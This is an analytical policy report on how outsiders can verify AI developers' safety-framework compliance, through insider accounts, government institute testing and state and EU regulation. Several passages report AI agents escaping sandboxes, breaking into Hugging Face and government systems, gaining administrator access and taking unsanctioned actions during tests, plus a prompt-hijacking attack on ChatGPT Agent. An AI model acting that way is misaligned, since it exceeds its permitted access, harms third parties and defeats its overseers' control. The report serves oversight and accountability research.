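For example, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick if the company was to keep to its release schedule. Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, repeated this account from The New York Times in a letter to Altman on 29 October 2026. They complained that OpenAI had left out the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The lawmakers got the story second-hand,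 so it proves little by itself. But a reviewer with access would know to look for a dated warning to an executive and the reply. Both would bear on whether OpenAI had the safeguards its framework requires for large-scale internal use.

### The accounts of 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported complaints from inside the company that OpenAI had squeezed the tests required by its Preparedness Framework into a single week to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. A member of the testing team, who also spoke anonymously, said the schedule had been tight but the team had finished the tests. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

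Both sides therefore agreed that testing took a week, but not on whether that was long enough. The framework set no minimum, so OpenAI probably met the literal terms of its promise to test. Outsiders had little other evidence at the time, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's system card until 8 August, nearly three months after the release.

Many former employees could not have spoken so freely, because OpenAI had asked them to sign non-disparagement agreements. Unlike confidentiality agreements, these forbid even accurate criticism that reveals no secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and so risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

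The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. This is the best documented of the 2024 cases, because the contracts were in writing and the company disputed only who had known about them. Members of the U.S. Senate later asked OpenAI to describe its policies against retaliation and say who receives reports made through its reporting channels.

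In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". In the full text, which VentureBeat reprinted, they asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate public warnings if other routes fail. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

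Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The criticism is fair, and a reviewer could not have used the letter to establish a breach. The letter is better evidence about the contracts, because several signatories had signed them. The contracts may also explain why the letter gave so few details.

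### The dismissals of October 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company was investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model and suspected that the three had passed information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had also hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. The security team found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. OpenAI fired all three a week later. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

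Two of the three link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him which communications it meant or when they took place. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies.

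Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, reports a different reason, saying OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Wang says the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself had not been a problem.

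OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct to Forlini, but published no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

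Nobody disputes the phone checks or the disappearing messages, and OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations. The dispute is over whether anyone shared confidential information. All three deny doing so, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak calls automatic deletion a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it probably is, but it also erased messages that could have supported either side and might have cleared him.

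A company can use a real rule violation as a pretext for firing someone. To find out whether OpenAI did, a reviewer would check whether other employees who used Signal or mishandled information kept their jobs. The researchers' views alone are a poor explanation for the firings, because they say nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Their closeness to outside evaluators would better explain why OpenAI singled them out, but so would a real leak. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, though OpenAI's investigation file might be. OpenAI could also easily check the three researchers' claim, reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that they talked to outsiders in coordination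 with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. Zvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recalls that Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for. Outsiders could therefore judge whether that action deserved dismissal, which they can't do in the 2026 case.

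Whatever the reason, the dismissals make outside review harder. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. The three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with external safety organisations. With written rules, staff could answer an evaluator's questions without guessing what is allowed, and the company could punish a real leak without appearing to punish cooperation. The rules would matter even under the November agreements, which limit whom evaluators may talk to.

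### Who the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Most promises in safety frameworks began as voluntary, so an employee who revealed that a company had broken one might have had no protection. Three legal routes offer more protection.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Reporting tool open since November 2025; protection against retaliation since August 2026 | Pending in Congress |
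| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of SB 53; a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities; violations of federal AI law; failure to respond to a specific danger |
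| Main gaps | Contractors; disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators | Broken promises that the Act does not require; in practice, probably most staff in the United States | Broken promises that involve neither a violation of federal law nor a specific danger |

SB 53 helps most with checking compliance because it requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it. An employee who reports a breach of that framework is therefore reporting a violation of the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is not the company's designated framework under SB 53, so an employee who revealed a breach of a promise found only there would have to show that the breach created a specific and substantial danger. Employees outside safety work have only California's general whistleblower law, which also protects reports of illegal conduct.

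SB 53 protects reports by covered employees to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. METR is not on that list, so the law would probably not have protected Korbak if he had told METR about a breach of the framework, though it might have if he had told his manager. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

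Anyone can send an anonymous report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, through an encrypted online tool. The EU's general whistleblower directive prohibits retaliation. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool too, but would struggle to rely on these protections against an American employer.

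The federal bill would cover the widest group of American workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to investigate AI companies, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what shape AI policy will take.

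Even under a good law, it is hard to prove why a company fired somebody. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues who see this will draw their own conclusions about the risk of objecting.

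### Weighing an insider's account

Insiders often make several claims at once, and a reviewer should separate them before deciding how much to believe. For example, "They skipped the review and the board didn't care" contains a claim about an event, which records can confirm, and a claim about attitudes, which records probably can't. The reviewer should then ask the same six questions about each claim.

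In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models first. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, recounted the episode in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that summer.

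| Question | Why it matters | The test in India |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person see it? | Stories pick up errors as they pass from one person to the next | No, Kokotajlo said others had told him |
| Is it dated? | A date leads to the right logs and the right version of the rules | Only to the year |
| Are there documents? | Memories fade, and a message written at the time doesn't | None that he published |
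| Has anyone confirmed it independently? | A second witness who heard it from the first adds nothing | Not at first |
| What does the person stand to gain or lose? | A grievance can colour an account; a personal sacrifice makes invention less likely | He was campaigning against OpenAI's practices, but had risked nearly $2 million to be able to speak |
| Has the company had a chance to reply? | It may have an innocent explanation, or confirm part of the story | Yes, and Microsoft denied it |

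At that point a careful reviewer would have called the claim unproven. Then Microsoft reversed itself and acknowledged the test. Because this admission was against Microsoft's interest, it outweighs the weak answers to the first three questions. The safety board's minutes would be the best evidence on other parts of the story, such as what its members did once they knew.

The case shows that weak testimony can be true. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand and vague, but the test had happened. When a claim is vague, the reviewer should therefore check the records, which here were the logs of which model answered Bing users in India. The case also shows that a company's representative may know less about an event than the person describing it, so the reviewer should ask what the representative checked before denying it. OpenAI's statement of 9 October offers no more documentary evidence than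 the researchers' letter, and OpenAI also has an interest in being believed.

### What insiders leave out

Insiders' accounts tend to come too late to prevent anything. The public learned about the Indian test in 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release, and about the hurried GPT-4o tests two months after that model's release. By then a company may have deleted the logs that could confirm the account.

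Many of the people who speak out have left the company. David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, quit in late September 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). People who leave in protest are more critical than the average employee, so their accounts may make a company look worse than it is. But critics who stay may keep quiet to protect their jobs, which may make it look better. A reviewer can't tell from the published accounts alone which effect is larger. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, so they may not know that the company has since fixed a problem.

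People can only report what they happened to see. Korbak and Balesni knew a great deal about monitoring agents and probably much less about, say, who had approved exemptions from the biological safeguards. Most of the well-known cases concern OpenAI, but this doesn't show that other developers keep their promises better, since they may have fewer employees willing to talk or attract less attention from journalists.

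An absence of whistleblowers is also weak evidence of compliance, especially when only a few people would know about a breach. Suppose that each person who knows about a breach has a 5% chance of reporting it publicly within a year, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 14% for 3 people, 46% for 12 and more than 99% for 100. If a few abrupt dismissals then cut each person's chance to 1%, the chance for 12 people falls to 11%. Outsiders would hear about fewer breaches even though compliance had not improved.

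Reviewers can correct for some of this by choosing whom to interview instead of waiting for volunteers. They could draw names at random from the staff list for the period, add everyone who left the relevant teams in the past year, and talk to each person without a manager present. Satisfied employees would then be as likely to be interviewed as angry ones, and nobody could infer from an interview that the employee had asked for it.

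## What government AI institutes can and cannot confirm

Government scientists can test the model itself, often before its release and with its protections switched off, whereas interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to repeat. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of this testing. In 2026, the Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both institutes learn a lot about what models can do but much less about how companies make decisions.

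### Legal footing and access

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can test for national security dangers because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has no regulatory powers, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

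The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Congress has not written the centre's role into law, and neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on its findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer adds half of a two-year $10 million loan to the US figure, which makes the British budget nearly six times as large.

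OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the centre in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that the centre had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure what someone could do after defeating them. The stated aims include sharing information and encouraging voluntary product improvements, but NIST did not mention checking whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

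The UK and US AI safety institutes have agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

### What a model test can confirm

| Part of a framework | What an institute's test can show | What only company records or staff can show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Whether the model can do the dangerous task | Whether executives applied the threshold as written |
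| Safeguards against misuse | Whether skilled testers can get past them | Whether they cover every route to the model, including internal tools and contractor platforms |
| Safeguards against misaligned models | Whether an agent exceeds its instructions during a test | Whether the company's monitoring would catch it in daily use |
| Security | Whether an attacker can hijack a product | Who can copy the model weights, and whether staff would notice |
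| Release decisions | When the company received the institute's findings | Whether the right people read them before approving the release |
| Staff objections | Nothing | Whether anyone raised them, and who saw them |

An institute can show that a model helps beginners with a laboratory task, but this may not establish whether the model has crossed a developer's threshold, which may be worded differently or depend on the developer's judgement. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns the pace of the company's progress, which nobody can measure by testing a model alone.

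The row on release decisions could be more useful than it looks. Suppose an institute tells a developer on 3 March about a serious weakness in its biological safeguards, and the developer releases the model on 10 March. If the developer were OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group should have read a report on the safeguards between those dates. A compliance reviewer could ask for that report and check whether it included the weakness. The institute and the reviewer would have to be allowed to compare documents, because the institute doesn't see the internal report and the reviewer needs to know what the institute wrote.

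### Tests of ChatGPT Agent in 2025

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses websites and uses a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI described the government testing of it that September. The US centre's team found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made them harmless, but the team combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

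OpenAI learned a good deal about the product's security from this, because its engineers had seen the flaws and misjudged them. It provided little evidence about whether OpenAI was complying with its Preparedness Framework, which covers harms far more severe than the hijacking of one person's session.

OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so its framework required adequate safeguards before release. The UK institute's staff attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5, with access to non-public details of how they worked, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some reports led to engineering fixes, so OpenAI's own testing had probably missed some gaps. OpenAI still decided whether the repaired safeguards were adequate, and the institute's findings don't show how it made that decision.

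### Tests in 2026

According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US centre found. These admissions are good evidence that the companies' own tests missed weaknesses, but they can't show how many remained.

The missing American findings are harder to interpret, because the US centre may have found nothing new or may have privately reported weaknesses that the companies did not publish. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government used export controls to force the model offline.

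From 25 to 28 July, the UK institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents powered by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, some of which reached real systems, and identified no resulting harm. At most 19 of the 122 tests, or 16%, included such an action. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that summer, and the institute's results make it less likely that these were peculiar to the companies' own test environments. But reduced safeguards contributed to the risk, so the rate for a released product could be quite different. The tests also cannot show whether either company's internal monitoring would have caught the same behaviour, which is what a framework's duties on internal use are about.

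The institutes can also test models with openly released weights without anyone's permission. In July, they jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If a developer releases a model's weights and promises in a framework that the model will refuse requests for such operations, this kind of test could come close to settling whether the promise holds.

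### When a system card suggests an endorsement

Much of what an institute finds before a release reaches the public through the developer's system card, so the developer chooses the words. A company might write, "We worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test our safeguards before launch and addressed the issues it found." That sentence could be true if the institute had four days to test an earlier version of the model, looked only at biological safeguards, and found twelve weaknesses, of which the company fixed nine and judged the other three minor. It would also be true if the institute had retested the final version and found no remaining weaknesses, which is what many readers would assume.

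When the UK government set up the institute, it stated that the evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. A system card that cites the institute is therefore reporting a test result, which does not imply that the institute approved the system.

In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI itself concluded that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. The US centre's observation in the same card, if anything, counted against that conclusion.

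A model card's mention of testing by a government institute proves little beyond the fact that some testing took place, unless the card includes the details. Readers can look for which version the institute tested, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, whether it retested the fixes, and whether it saw the passage before publication. An institute can correct a misleading account if it can publish its own, but the US centre largely lost the ability to publish its own accounts in 2026.

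### What changed in 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licences, and it gives NIST, the centre's parent, only a consulting role.

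The government therefore has its own secret capability threshold, separate from the developers'. The NSA could designate a model as covered while its developer announced that it was below Critical, and the public could not compare the two judgements. The administration has also kept the testing procedure secret. It completed the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

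*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says that within about a week of the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. They had also had it take down the May announcement of its new agreements, according to the report, but the centre was still testing models internally. The ban was not total, since NIST published the joint findings on Kimi K3 in July, but in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

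Its leadership was also unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST has also run the centre since then. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

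Britain changed less. Westminster Brief reports that in May an MP told the government it was not enough to rely on voluntary commitments through the institute, and the minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots. According to eWeek, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since defended voluntary testing but has not ruled out a law on pre-release testing.

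### Should the institutes check compliance?

Unlike private testers, government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, can work with classified information, and already hold dated records of what they told each company. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, sees a gap between the UK institute's technical skill and any regulatory action. It wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Under that plan, the UK institute could keep testing while the regulator enforced the rules.

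In the United States, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would have the centre license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for the centre. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing work into law and authorise $20 million. According to Transformer, the larger bill has almost no chance of passing in this Congress, though some lawmakers may revive parts of it.

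The best argument against giving the institutes a compliance role is that they could lose access to models. Developers hand over unreleased models with the protections removed, and they can expect a private report and time to fix the problems. If the same report could lead to a fine, their lawyers would probably advise them to share less. OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve the centre's power and fund it better. It may simply value the testing, but it is also easy for a company to support a body that finds flaws and can't punish anyone. A law compelling access would address the objection, though testers would lose some of the informal help that makes their work quicker.

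Political control is a more immediate problem in the United States. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A government feuding with a developer also has a motive to find that the developer broke its promises, and Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

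Ordinary economic policy can also create a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department exists to promote growth. When the UK government announced its institute's stronger focus on security, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and it hoped to sign more such agreements with leading AI companies. The institute might still judge Anthropic fairly, but a minister who wanted another agreement would not welcome a finding of noncompliance.

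The public would benefit less from findings kept secret. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible because open findings help other researchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Outsiders would also be unable to catch errors if a government body judged compliance in secret. The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision.

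The administration has so far left much of the checking to the companies. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the firms that signed the White House accord in September promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are complying with the accord.

For each model they test before release, the institutes could publish the test dates, the model version, the risks covered and the safeguards removed. They could also state whether the developer's system card describes their findings fairly. They could do this without becoming inspectors, and none of it would help an attacker. Where a framework requires the developer to publish its test results, as OpenAI's does, an institute's statement that the card left out a serious finding would be direct evidence of a possible breach.

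## What regulators can demand and enforce

AI institutes test models with the developer's agreement. Regulators can order a company to produce documents, take it to court and fine it, and the European Commission can also have a model tested without the developer's consent. These powers help establish compliance only if the law makes the company's framework binding and the regulator has some way of noticing a breach. California has made frameworks binding, but no regulator yet has a reliable way to notice breaches.

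### California's SB 53

The strictest duties in SB 53 fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessments, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

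California requires the company to publish a transparency report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

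None of these documents is a report on compliance. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent could therefore escape from a sandbox and break into another company's systems without its developer having to file a report.

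Legislators removed several stronger provisions before the bill passed. An August 2025 version required annual compliance audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of internally used models, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Office of Emergency Services instead receives confidential summaries of those assessments.

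The law as enacted gives the state no right to inspect a developer or test its models. The attorney general can sue if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or doesn't follow its framework. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

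SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This would matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. If the Preparedness Framework counted under the law, and a court rejected OpenAI's reading of it but found that reading reasonable, the company could escape a penalty for saying that it had complied. The exemption covers only statements, so it would not excuse the failure to comply.

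When a company redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general can demand that version with a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, but needs some reason to look. That reason will probably come from an employee, a journalist or an incident that outsiders have already noticed.

### New York, Illinois and the new auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian model. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, so it could ask for better evidence of compliance without new legislation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California,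 New York does not require an audit.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to publish a framework, update it annually and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on this one, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the law also sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the audit results. The annual audit is the only measure in any of these state laws that would routinely give somebody other than the developer access to its records. Its value will depend largely on whether the auditors test what staff did over the whole year or mainly read documents.

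California has started with rules for auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. The register could keep out firms that sell easy certificates, but it could also shrink an already small supply of qualified people, particularly if the state decides that organisations such as METR must register before they review a developer. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Virginia legislators have asked a state commission to recommend a licensing law and could consider a bill in early 2027.

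### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale risks to public health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also test their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply whatever the company has promised, so a developer that follows a poor framework can still break the law.

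Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter agree to write a framework, implement it and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They also agree to send the office a report on each model when they put it on the market, and normally to have outside evaluators test the model. They agree to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

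Under the code, signatories must also assess at least once a year whether they have adhered to their own framework, and give the assessment to the AI Office. It must list any breaches, explain why they happened and set out what the company will do about them. None of the American laws requires companies to file such an assessment. The code's assessment is still a self-report, but a company that left out a known breach would be misleading a regulator that can ask for the evidence.

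Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to supply documents and information by a set date, and can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

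The EU AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so the European Commission may struggle to demand information about a model that a developer uses only internally in California. Testing a model, whether the Commission or a government institute does it, also can't show who approved the release. The power to demand documents is therefore more useful for checking compliance, provided the Commission knows what to ask for.

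| Law | Timing | What the regulator gets | Most likely route to discovering a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Framework, model reports, summaries of internal risk, some incident reports | An employee, the press or an investigation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The same, plus whatever the new office requires |
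| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Framework, model reports, audit results | The auditor |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Standards for auditors and a register of them; nothing from developers | A registered auditor, if a developer hires one |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties since August 2025, Commission powers since August 2026 | Unredacted framework, model reports, incident reports, the company's own assessment of its adherence | That assessment, or a demand for documents |

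Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked biological classifiers for eleven months, and this lapse is a good test of these arrangements. The company did not know about the gap, so neither an SB 53 filing nor a European adherence assessment would have included it. The Commission could have asked for the list of accounts that bypassed the classifiers, but would have had no particular reason to. An Illinois auditor who compared that list with the approved exemptions might have found the gap in the first year.

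### California's suit against OpenAI

In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court.

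The suit makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

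Much of California's case against OpenAI concerns the company's promises about safety. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. He writes that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

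Bonta also cites incidents in which agents allegedly obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and in which models entered Australian government websites in June 2026 and read non-public data. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number gives little indication of how serious they were.

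OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations, which supports his point about other labs, but that point is a weak answer to the allegation that OpenAI's testing did not match what the company said about it.

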